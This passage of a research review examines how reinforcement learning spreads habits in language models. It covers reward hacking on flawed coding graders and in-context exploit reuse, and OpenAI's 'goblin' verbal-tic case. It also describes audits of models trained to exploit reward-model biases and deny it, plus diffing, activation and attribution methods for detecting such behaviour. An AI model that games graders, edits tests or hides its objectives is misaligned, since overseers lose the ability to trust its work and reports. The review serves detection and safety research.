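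Explicit instructions did not stop the behavior either. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, always with a prompt that described it as a programmer. They then tested it with four different prompts. The untrained model did not hack with any of them.

| Prompt during the test | Hacking rate after training |
|---|---|
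| Programmer, as in training | 49.8% |
| None beyond the model's default | 41.8% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% |
| Hacking forbidden | 53.6% |

The standard deviations are 6 to 9 points, so these figures don't show that the prohibition made hacking more common, but it clearly didn't prevent hacking. Zhao and colleagues propose that the hacking spreads because a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every prompt. In their account, training changes behavior across prompts if the training prompt evokes something close to that persona, but the changes stay tied to the training prompt if it is more unusual.

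They tested this by fine-tuning 120 models on four behaviors, including hacking, with 15 prompts. The further a prompt's internal representation was from the default, the more the behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. In a follow-up, they first trained a model to respond to an unusual prompt as it would by default. Hacking learned under that prompt then spread much more widely. These models learned by imitating examples, so the results only indirectly support the explanation for reinforcement learning.

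Their reinforcement learning runs also show the value of keeping an exploit rare. With a KL penalty, hacking stayed at zero with all four prompts, even though the penalty's weight was only 0.05, tiny compared with the advantage of a single success. The penalty may have worked because it acted at every step while the exploit was still rare. However, it also prevented most of the improvement in honest coding. Applying a similar penalty only to the model's behavior under its default prompt kept hacking at or below 0.2% and preserved most of the improvement.

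### Ordinary training and training that rewards misbehavior

Reinforcement learning on code could in principle increase hacking even when the scoring has no flaw. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) compared training with exploitable scoring to training with protected tests. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, a short constitution, or list of rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. One version of the constitution only assigned the rules to the model, and another justified them with a value. They then trained the models taught each version for 50 steps on coding tasks, under one of the two scoring conditions.

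The researchers measured hacking with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass. After training with protected tests, the model with assigned rules passed 0.5% of these tasks and the model with justified rules passed 6.4%. After training with exploitable scoring, they passed 52% and 13%, respectively. On a second set of impossible tasks involving larger software projects, training with protected tests reduced hacking below its starting level.

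Rewarding exploits therefore seems to be the main cause, at least for the model with assigned rules. The gap for the other model is less certain, because Khursheed and colleagues ran the training with protected tests only once per model. The two kinds of training also differed in more than scoring, since one used only bug fixes and the other included several kinds of programming.

Training with protected tests also had side effects. Lying under pressure rose from 18.6% to 25.2% of answers in one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other. The first model's hacking rate also rose, from 23% to 30%, on a set of mostly non-coding tasks with obvious ways to game the grading. Attributing every such change to rewarded exploits would therefore overstate the exploits' effect.

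Models that had learned the constitution still picked up hacking on code, even when the researchers mixed in questions that rewarded following the rules. On the mostly non-coding tasks, however, they hacked about half as often as the original model did after the same exploitable training.

### Repeating a hack within one context

A model can repeat an exploit without any change to its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models word games and puzzles, along with access to some files. They hid shortcuts among the files, such as the answer to the puzzle, and the software recorded a hack whenever a model used one.

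In one experiment, models played ten rounds of the word-guessing game Wordle with all earlier rounds still in their context (the text a model can see as it responds). Three commercial models sometimes found the hidden answer, often only after several rounds, and once they had used it, they almost always did so again. Two other models never hacked in this setting. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" based on this result, which comes from 20 ten-game runs per model.

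The weights were fixed throughout, so the model did not change in the lasting way the word suggests. A model that has found the answer file can see in its context where the file is and that using it worked. A fresh context contains neither fact, so the model would have to find the file again. Some of the contrast may also come from differences between runs, since a run with one hack is more likely to be one where the model was inclined to search the files.

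Frozen models also hacked more often when the games were harder. Training can't explain this, so some of the link between hard problems and hacking may exist before any exploit has earned a reward. Telling the frozen models not to hack reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, whereas the trained Qwen3-4B hacked about as often when told not to as it did under its training prompt.

### If the exploit stopped paying

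In every training experiment with exploitable scoring, the flaw stayed open until training ended. These experiments show that a rare behavior can take over while it is rewarded. The later tests on new problems and with new prompts used frozen models, so they measure how far the behavior spread, not how long it would last under further training. Khursheed and colleagues could have tested persistence by training with protected tests after the exploitable training, but they ran the protected training on models that had not yet learned to hack that way.

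In the first phase of Wu and Tang's runs, tampering that went unrewarded declined within about ten steps. This is the closest thing to a test of withdrawing the reward, but most of those attempts had never earned one, and an exploit that has been rewarded thousands of times may be much harder to remove. By the onset in SimHack, a single step with the usual 256 rollouts already contains at least 128 hacks, so even there repetition contributes far more to the habit than the first rare success does.

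Under GRPO, repairing the scoring would discourage hacks only in groups that also contain correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, hacked in 85% of its sampled answers. Suppose all its other answers were correct. If the hacks were spread evenly over the problems, 27% of groups of eight would contain only failed hacks, and training on the other 73% would reduce hacking. But if the model always hacked on 85% of the problems and always solved the rest, no group would have mixed results, and the repair would not reduce hacking.

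## A reward-trained habit in deployed models: OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins unusually often. OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward used in training and tried to remove the habit. There is good evidence that the model acquired the habit and some evidence that it spread, but weaker evidence about what remained once the reward was gone.

### How OpenAI traced the habit

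Users complained that GPT-5.1, which launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff then checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

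A larger increase came with GPT-5.4, and this time the mentions clustered among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. ChatGPT's personalities work through a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

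A playful prompt would produce playful words even if training had never rewarded them, so OpenAI also examined the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

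That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. Outputs that mentioned goblins were probably also more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the output would show how much the word itself raised the score.

Even a tiny bonus for mentioning goblins could have been enough to create the habit. OpenAI does not name its training algorithm, but under GRPO, if eight answers earn equal scores except that four get an extra 0.01 for mentioning a goblin, those four have an advantage of +1 and the other four have −1.

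OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high", but training rewarded this kind of metaphor repeatedly, so the case is closer to repetition than to a single large reward. The 2.5% figure is Nerdy's share of the responses users received, and OpenAI does not give Nerdy's share of the training episodes.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. To see whether the habit spread, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

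A change in weights that both prompts share could produce this pattern. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's log-odds multiplies its probability by about the same factor, whatever the starting probability. For example, adding 1.39 raises one word from 1% to 3.9% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%. Both probabilities roughly quadruple, so the first word remains about ten times as common as the second.

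The two rates would also rise together if something else in training, such as another reward for lively writing, favored creature words under every prompt. A second run from the same starting point, without the Nerdy reward, could distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI does not report one.

The habit spread much less evenly across personalities in the models that people used. OpenAI published a chart showing how goblin mentions changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 for each personality. The figures below come from Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) and PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*.

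| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Slight decrease | Just under 1 |

If the habit had spread proportionally, the default personality would also have mentioned goblins about 40 times as often as before. The two results can both be right, because the chart compares two finished models in ordinary use, while the training curves follow a model as it learns. Later training may have reduced the habit outside the Nerdy prompt, or the other personalities' instructions may have suppressed it. Either way, most of the habit in GPT-5.4 was still tied to the prompt where it had been rewarded.

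The chart also suggests that the prompt alone did not cause the goblin mentions. If the 2.5% and 66.7% describe GPT-5.4, and most other responses used the default personality, then Nerdy responses mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other responses in GPT-5.2, compared with 78 times as often in GPT-5.4. If the prompt's wording stayed the same, training would account for most of that increase.

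None of these figures is an absolute rate. A 64% rise could take the default personality from 10 mentions per million responses to about 16, or from 10 per thousand to about 16. An ordinary user would easily notice only the second.

Zhao and colleagues included a goblin habit in their fine-tuning experiments, and their test prompts included the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Their account of how habits spread would explain some leakage from Nerdy training if ChatGPT represents the Nerdy and default prompts similarly. OpenAI has not reported measuring that similarity.

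### Model outputs as training data

OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit. The reward favors playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so goblins become more common in the model's rollouts. OpenAI then uses some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them becomes more likely to mention goblins in its next rollouts.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These findings make the loop plausible, but its size is unknown because OpenAI does not say how many examples there were or how many came from models trained on the Nerdy reward.

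Imitation can keep a habit going after the reward has ended, because the model learns to copy the examples regardless of the reward they received. Replay also reuses old experience, but with imitation the text can be used to train a new model that never received the reward. A small share of such examples may be enough if later reinforcement learning amplifies the habit, as it did with the cheating examples that Khalifa and colleagues used.

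Without further reward, how long the loop would sustain a habit depends on how much of each new model's fine-tuning data the previous model wrote. Suppose that share is *m*, the rest of the data mentions goblins at the normal rate, and each new model mentions goblins as often as its data does. The excess over the normal rate is then multiplied by *m* with each generation, so it halves each time if the previous model wrote half of the examples.

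Whoever selects the examples may prefer playful ones. If this makes goblins *s* times as common among the selected answers, each round of training multiplies a habit well above the normal rate by about *ms*, so the habit grows when *ms* is above 1. With half of the data from the previous model (*m* = 0.5), selection would have to more than double the frequency of goblins for the habit to grow without any further reward.

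### Retiring the personality and removing the reward

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring a prompt does not retrain the model, so this drop was not extinction. If the responses that would have been Nerdy instead mentioned goblins as often as all the others, goblin mentions would fall by about two-thirds without any change in the weights.

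For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

That increase may not be strong evidence of persistence, because OpenAI says only that GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, not that it trained without the Nerdy reward. If the reward was still active for part of its training, GPT-5.5 could have acquired the habit in the same way as its predecessor. If not, it probably learned the habit from its fine-tuning data, which would mean the habit had passed from one model to the next.

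Some outside evidence suggests that the habit was real but narrow. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, which had plotted creature words in its own traffic and confirmed the trend across GPT models. But the post's own short tests mostly failed to produce mentions of goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 chose "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" five times. In ten short conversations about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 did not mention goblins at all.

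The post, published before OpenAI's explanation, cited these results as evidence against an effect of training on human feedback. But one-word answers are a poor test of a habit that appears mainly in metaphors. And finding no goblins in ten conversations is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with goblins appearing in as many as 26% of conversations.

When OpenAI employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, and the result, shown in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, looks more like a goblin. In response, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

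PC Gamer called the instruction a band-aid and doubted that OpenAI had addressed the root cause. The criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, since the instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the goblins back. It is less fair for later models, because OpenAI changed both the reward and the data for them.

It is still unclear whether those changes worked. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5 and gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing firm Graphite, measured other habits in GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model used em dashes 88% less than people did before ChatGPT existed, and well-known signs of AI writing 29% less than human writers, but described what things are *not* 12 times as often as people do. A model can therefore lose the habits that readers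 complain about and still have others, so fewer mentions of goblins would not by itself show that its training had stopped producing tics.

### Signs of the habit before GPT-5.1

The words "goblin" and "gremlin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers well before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a linguistics blog post, reports that the blogger's own chats contained "gremlin" in November 2024, in an answer from GPT-4o, and "goblin" in March 2025. Both words became frequent that spring. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started before the company first noticed it.

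The blogger guesses that the words came from Tumblr, where users call themselves goblins and gremlins, and cites reports of 2024 deals that gave OpenAI access to Tumblr and Reddit posts. The timing fits only loosely. The blogger also reports that the creatures appeared in casual chats but not when the blogger gave Codex authoritative instructions.

OpenAI argues that if words like "goblin" came from an internet trend, they would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT instead of clustering under the Nerdy personality. That argument is weak if the words belong to a casual style, because a playful prompt would bring them out whatever their origin. The audit of the reward and the 40-fold rise under Nerdy are better evidence that training strengthened the habit.

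An early habit is compatible with that explanation, since the words had to appear in some answers before the reward could favor them. But a model trained without the reward would also have mentioned goblins sometimes, which affects how much of the later habit to attribute to the reward. The 175% rise OpenAI reported after GPT-5.1 may also reflect other changes between the two models, since OpenAI did not separate the effect of the Nerdy reward from the rest of GPT-5.1's training.

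### Other verbal tics

Similar habits seem to be common. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (first released in April as *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*), Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) originally reported testing 160,000 responses from eight models. They searched English and Chinese answers for stock praise, hedges, transitions and overused words such as "delve", and combined the results into an index. All eight models had tics, with scores from 0.295 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.590 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

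Subjective tasks produced four to six times as many tics as objective ones, and the rate roughly doubled between the first and the twentieth turn of a conversation. The increase within a conversation cannot come from new training. The model may be copying phrases from its own earlier answers, much as the models playing Wordle repeated their hacks.

The original version names training on human preferences as the cause, on the theory that raters reward agreeable and polite answers. Its experiments do not test this, because they compare finished models from different companies, which also differ in their text data and in many other ways. The raw responses are not public, so the counts are hard to check. In November, Wu and colleagues turned the paper into a critical review and wrote in its abstract that comparable measurements for the newest models remain sparse.

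Other studies find habits that are harder to explain by a taste for flattery. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that leading models overuse rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and inanimate subjects, compared with paraphrases of the same text. The effects differed between models and were smaller in essays than in conversations. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, describes a preprint on sentences that deny one thing to assert something grander. The preprint found early signs that models overuse the device in some genres and underuse it in others, so a single reward that favored it everywhere would not explain the pattern.

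The goblin investigation could go further because OpenAI had the training outputs and their scores. For most other tics, a first test would be to count the same phrases in one model before and after each training stage. This would show which stage introduced the habit, but identifying the cause would still require a second run without the suspected reward.

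## Detecting which training episodes left a habit

To trace a habit to a rare reward, an investigator has to show that the model has the habit, that reinforcement learning caused it, and that particular episodes were responsible. Each step requires more access than the one before.

| To establish | Access needed |
|---|---|
| The model has an unusual habit | Its outputs |
| Reinforcement learning caused it | Weights or next-token probabilities from before and after training, preferably with checkpoints (saved copies) in between |
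| Particular episodes caused it | Logs of every rollout and reward, plus checkpoints from which to restart training |

OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without "goblin" identified a reward that favored the habit, but not the episodes that created it.

### How many answers it takes to see a rare habit

Suppose a habit appears in one answer in 10,000. The chance that *n* answers all lack it is 0.9999^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or about 30,000. An auditor therefore needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance that at least one contains the habit, and then has to notice it.

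Showing that training made the habit more common takes many more answers. If the rate doubled from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, a standard comparison would need about 470,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level.

An auditor needs fewer answers when they know which prompts trigger the habit. A habit that appears in 1% of answers to 1% of prompts also has an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, but an auditor who uses those prompts needs only about 300 answers to see it.

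### Blind audits

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it did so. Four human teams then investigated the model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not every team succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) is an Anthropic replication that used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The model first learned about the biases from documents. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then taught it to exploit them and to deny doing so. The trained model almost never confessed under automated questioning, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

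Two indirect techniques also failed. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it complete a text about the assistant. In the original model, the first revealed the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero, with 100 samples per technique. Even if the first technique's true rate were still 1.2%, there would be about a 30% chance that none of its 100 samples revealed a bias, so only the second technique clearly did worse than before.

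Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the model's internal activity into features, and found one feature that became active when the model exploited several different biases. This feature might have helped an auditor find the hidden objective, but nobody tested that, and it also responded to chemistry and other technical text.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of access in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

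| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a supplied opening, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the first three techniques did no better than chat, so the gain came from trying many different prompts. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped mainly when the model had learned its behavior from documents and had been trained less strongly not to confess.

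A habit learned from reward may be harder to find. Models trained on demonstrations of a behavior were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing it, and reward training provides no such documents. The investigator also knew that every model had a hidden behavior.

### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor with both versions of a model can exaggerate the difference between them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) works with *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. At each step, it samples from

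logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before).

If training raised a word's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, setting α to 1 would raise it to about 1 in 1,000, and setting α to 2 to about 1 in 100.

In one test, a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad, gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification raised the rate to 1 in 30, so an auditor would need about 90 answers instead of 30,000 to detect the behavior.

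Another test used reinforcement learning on a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. The model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before training, but complied about 1% of the time afterwards. After 5% of the training, ordinary sampling still produced 50,000 refusals, while the amplified model complied once in 25 attempts. Goodfire points out that such a result shows the direction of the change, but not how common the behavior is in the real model.

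Kocher and colleagues run both models on ordinary web text instead of having them generate answers. At each position, they record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then list the tokens that were recorded most often. On the replicated model with 52 biases, the list included words related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language).

This success probably overstates how well the method would find a habit learned from reward. The model had trained on documents that discussed chocolate and Kotlin, so the words may reflect the documents' topics as much as the model's behavior. The researchers also matched words to a known list of biases. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model did with it.

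Comparisons can also find real changes but miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model trained to assume its user was female. Two comparison methods reported that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) adds statistical tests to such searches to reduce false alarms. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* looks for the strongest single direction in the difference between two models' weights.

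### A direction for taking shortcuts

Wu and Tang looked for internal signs of reward hacking in their two small coding models. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In one pair, a worker paid per closed ticket either closes tickets without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. For 60 of the pairs, they recorded the model's internal activity at the last token and averaged the differences:

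*d* = (1/60) Σ (*hᵢ*⁺ − *hᵢ*⁻),

where *hᵢ*⁺ is the activity for the shortcut sentence and *hᵢ*⁻ the activity for its honest counterpart. The result, *d*, is the *shortcut direction*. Projecting a rollout's activity onto *d* gives the rollout a score. The method ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly.

The average score rose along with hacking when the models could edit the tests, and stayed flat in runs where they could not. In 97% of random pairings, a rollout with hacking scored higher than one without. For the comparison directions for verbosity, formality and code style, the figure was only 51% to 57%. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated also separated the two groups less well than the hacking score did.

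The direction barely changed during training. When recomputed after training, with or without access to the tests, it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, where 1 means identical directions. Engineers can therefore compute it once and use it throughout a run.

A 97% separation is still too weak to find a very rare exploit. If the scores of hacking and honest rollouts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of hacks also flags about 8% of honest rollouts. In a million rollouts that include 100 hacks, it would flag 90 hacks and about 84,000 honest rollouts. The score also describes how a rollout was produced, not which earlier rollouts made the model produce it.

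### Measuring reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning might also leave a general tendency to do whatever earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, test for this by training two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards a feature *f*, such as a particular coding style, while the developer wants the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. The measure is

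grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader rewards *f* − rate of *f* when the developer wants *f*.

If the copies use the style in 70% and 40% of their answers, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favor.

Højmark and colleagues ran the test on several checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while differences between other authorities stayed near zero. On two tests of honesty, the late checkpoint's behavior also depended much more on which conduct the documents described as rewarded. To validate the measure, they tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, versus 33 for the original model.

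This is evidence that a whole training run changed a broad tendency. A gap of zero would not rule out a narrow habit, since a model can learn to skip difficult tests without taking a grader into account.

### Scoring individual episodes

*Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior. The most direct method is to leave an example out, retrain and compare the two models. Methods that need less compute use gradients, which show how each example would change the weights.

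Most of these methods assume a fixed dataset, but in online reinforcement learning an episode changes the policy, which then generates different episodes. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that errors from ignoring this effect may grow exponentially over successive rounds. Gradients cannot trace the effect because the learner samples its actions at random.

Hu and colleagues therefore score episodes within one round of PPO, where the learner collects a batch of records and trains on it. The investigator chooses a target *f*, such as the logarithm of the probability of an action, and gives record *i* the score

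*Iᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* ∇*f*(θ*ⱼ*) · ∇*L*(θ*ⱼ*, *zᵢ*).

Here θ*ⱼ* is the set of weights at step *j*, *L* is PPO's objective for the record *zᵢ*, and the sum covers the steps that used that record. The score is positive when training on the record moves the weights in a direction that makes the action more likely. To measure effects on performance instead, one can use the average of each action's log-probability times its advantage as the target.

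In the slot machine example from the policy-gradient calculation, when the probability of choosing arm 2 is 5%, a jackpot scores 2 × 49 × 0.95² = 88 and a losing pull scores −1.8. The jackpot is easy to find, but its score overstates its effect. At the learning rate of 0.05, the score implies that the probability will rise from 5% to over 400%, but it actually rises to 84.7%. The formula assumes that each update is small, so it is least accurate for the largest rewards.

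Hu and colleagues tested the scores in six simulated environments. Removing the records scored as harmful and repeating the round from the same checkpoint consistently improved the policy. In a small grid game, they replayed the game many times from the same positions and found that the harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantages. Such replays can also help distinguish luck from a breakthrough, which is impossible from a single reward.

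Filtering every round let the learner match standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. For a 2.7-billion-parameter language model learning to avoid toxic text, filtering discarded about half the records and made training roughly four times faster. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses a similar filter for other language-model training.

These tests show that the scores help to choose training data, which is easier than finding the cause of a habit. The filter could even keep a lucky reward and remove the episodes that would correct it. Suppose a batch contains 95 pulls of arm 1, four losing pulls of arm 2 and one jackpot. The filter takes its standard of good performance from the same batch, where the jackpot's advantage of 49 outweighs the four losses of −1. The jackpot would score as helpful and the losing pulls as harmful, so the filter would remove the evidence against arm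 2.

Adding up local scores over thousands of updates still misses an episode's effect on which episodes come later. After one jackpot, the learner may pull arm 2 again and hit another. A local score credits the second jackpot to its own round, although the learner would seldom have pulled arm 2 again without the first. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, so a score can't be read as an estimate of what would have happened without the episode.

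### Removing stored experiences

*Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent made of 20 small networks. Each group of 5,000 stored experiences trains about half of the networks, chosen at random. Running only the other networks gives an estimate of how the agent would behave if it had not trained on that group.

For a simulated humanoid, this took about a day. Retraining without each group in turn would have taken an estimated 462 days, and retraining without each individual experience would have taken more than 6,000 years.

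In another test, Hiraoka and colleagues inserted 5,000 experiences halfway through training whose rewards had the opposite sign and were 100 times larger. The method rated this group as highly influential on value learning in seven of eight tasks, but the group appeared helpful by a measure of error in the value estimates.

The method cannot isolate one reward among 5,000, and changing the network's design changes what the agent learns. It also misses a group's effect on later data collection, because the networks that never trained on that group still learned from experiences the whole agent collected afterwards. Even the slow retraining method reuses that data, so it is not a twin run.

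### Attribution with a known cause

Attribution is easiest to judge when the researcher already knows which episodes caused the habit. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a habit in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Nautiyal first trained the model on ten examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During GRPO, about half of the model's rollouts could earn a bonus of 8 for including "QZXBT".

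An earlier version of the experiment confirmed that the bonuses mattered. Retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing equal numbers of other rollouts had no effect. The examples also had a strong effect on their own, since the first run still showed the habit about 65% of the time without the bonuses.

In the main experiment, the bonus was available only for the first 200 of 1,000 steps. Among the steps that had changed the model, every method performed at chance in identifying those responsible for the habit. Across all steps, gradient scores were more than four times as precise as chance, but ranking steps by the size of their gradients, without reference to the habit, did about as well.

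Scoring rollouts one at a time also gave unstable results. After Nautiyal corrected for how typical each answer was, ranking rollouts by the gradient's direction placed those with the habit above others 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in three runs. With a new sample of answers from the second model, its figure fell from 62% to 53%, close to chance. Gradients from the "QZXBT" tokens alone gave a more consistent signal, but Nautiyal has not yet developed this into a working method.

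At the end of training, 800 steps after the bonus stopped, the three models still used the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. This may be residue, but the main experiment had no control copy to compare against. It also had no KL penalty, so later training may not have discouraged the habit.

### Identifying one rare episode

Logs can supply candidate episodes, such as the earliest rewarded examples of the habit and those with the largest advantages, but the logs have to contain the full text. Nautiyal's logs stored only hashes, short codes that cannot be turned back into answers, so the rollout tests had to use newly generated answers.

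The decisive test is to rerun training from a checkpoint saved before the candidate episode, changing only that episode's reward. A control run should instead change the reward of an unrelated episode that produced an equally large update, because any large disturbance might change how training proceeds.

One pair of runs would not be enough. The three final rates in Nautiyal's main experiment have a standard deviation of 30 points. With that much variation between independent runs, it takes about 16 runs with the reward and 16 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point effect. For a 5-point effect, it takes about 565 of each. Starting the runs from a shared checkpoint should reduce these numbers if the runs stay similar to each other.

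Even a well-run experiment may find no difference because the learner would have discovered the same exploit a few steps later. In that case, the flaw in the scoring caused the habit, and no single episode was necessary for it.

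## Attempts to undo learned habits

An engineer can try to remove a habit without knowing which episode caused it, most simply by continuing to train the model on something else. This sometimes removes a learned behavior within a few steps, but some effects of training outlast the setting that produced them.

### Later training with other aims

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting called β affects how far the model moves from its starting point. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) tested whether a temporary change in β has a lasting effect on Mistral-7B, an open model. One copy trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01. Pollanen repeated the comparison with five random seeds and scored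 the copies on a few short problems. A positive score means the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Skill | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The copies that had spent time at 0.02 did worse on all three skills, but the evidence is weak. The difference on the third skill is not statistically significant. A second test of the logic scores gave *p* = 0.0625, the lowest value possible for that test with five pairs.

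Pollanen calls the result hysteresis, but the second copy also trained for twice as long. A run of 400 steps at 0.01 would show whether extra training alone causes the loss. Pollanen describes a higher β as stronger pressure from the preferences, but in the usual derivation a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. On that reading, the damage followed a period of tighter constraint, which makes the extra training a more plausible cause.

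Later training can also erase a gain quickly. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) followed a 30-billion-parameter multilingual model through three rounds of training. The first round used GRPO and included rewards for following instructions in Indian languages. The model then had an F1 score of 50.44 on answering questions in those languages from a supplied passage. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

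In the second round, a judge model rewarded whichever answers it preferred, and no reward term covered copying from a passage. After 20 steps, the score had fallen to 17.67. In the third round, Raj and colleagues replaced the reward with *distillation*, which trains one model to match another's next-token probabilities. The teacher was the model's own checkpoint from the end of the first round. After 20 steps, the score had risen to 47.13, about 90% of the way back to its earlier level. The old behavior had mostly returned, but the typical answer was 26 characters long, compared with 18 after the first round.

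Distillation could also remove a habit if the engineer had saved a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, but that checkpoint would lack everything useful the model has learned since. Raj and colleagues report the fast recovery for one branch of training and one benchmark. It does not prove that the skill had survived in the weights, because the teacher supplied it again. Testing that would require a comparison with a model that had never had the skill and went through the same 20 steps.

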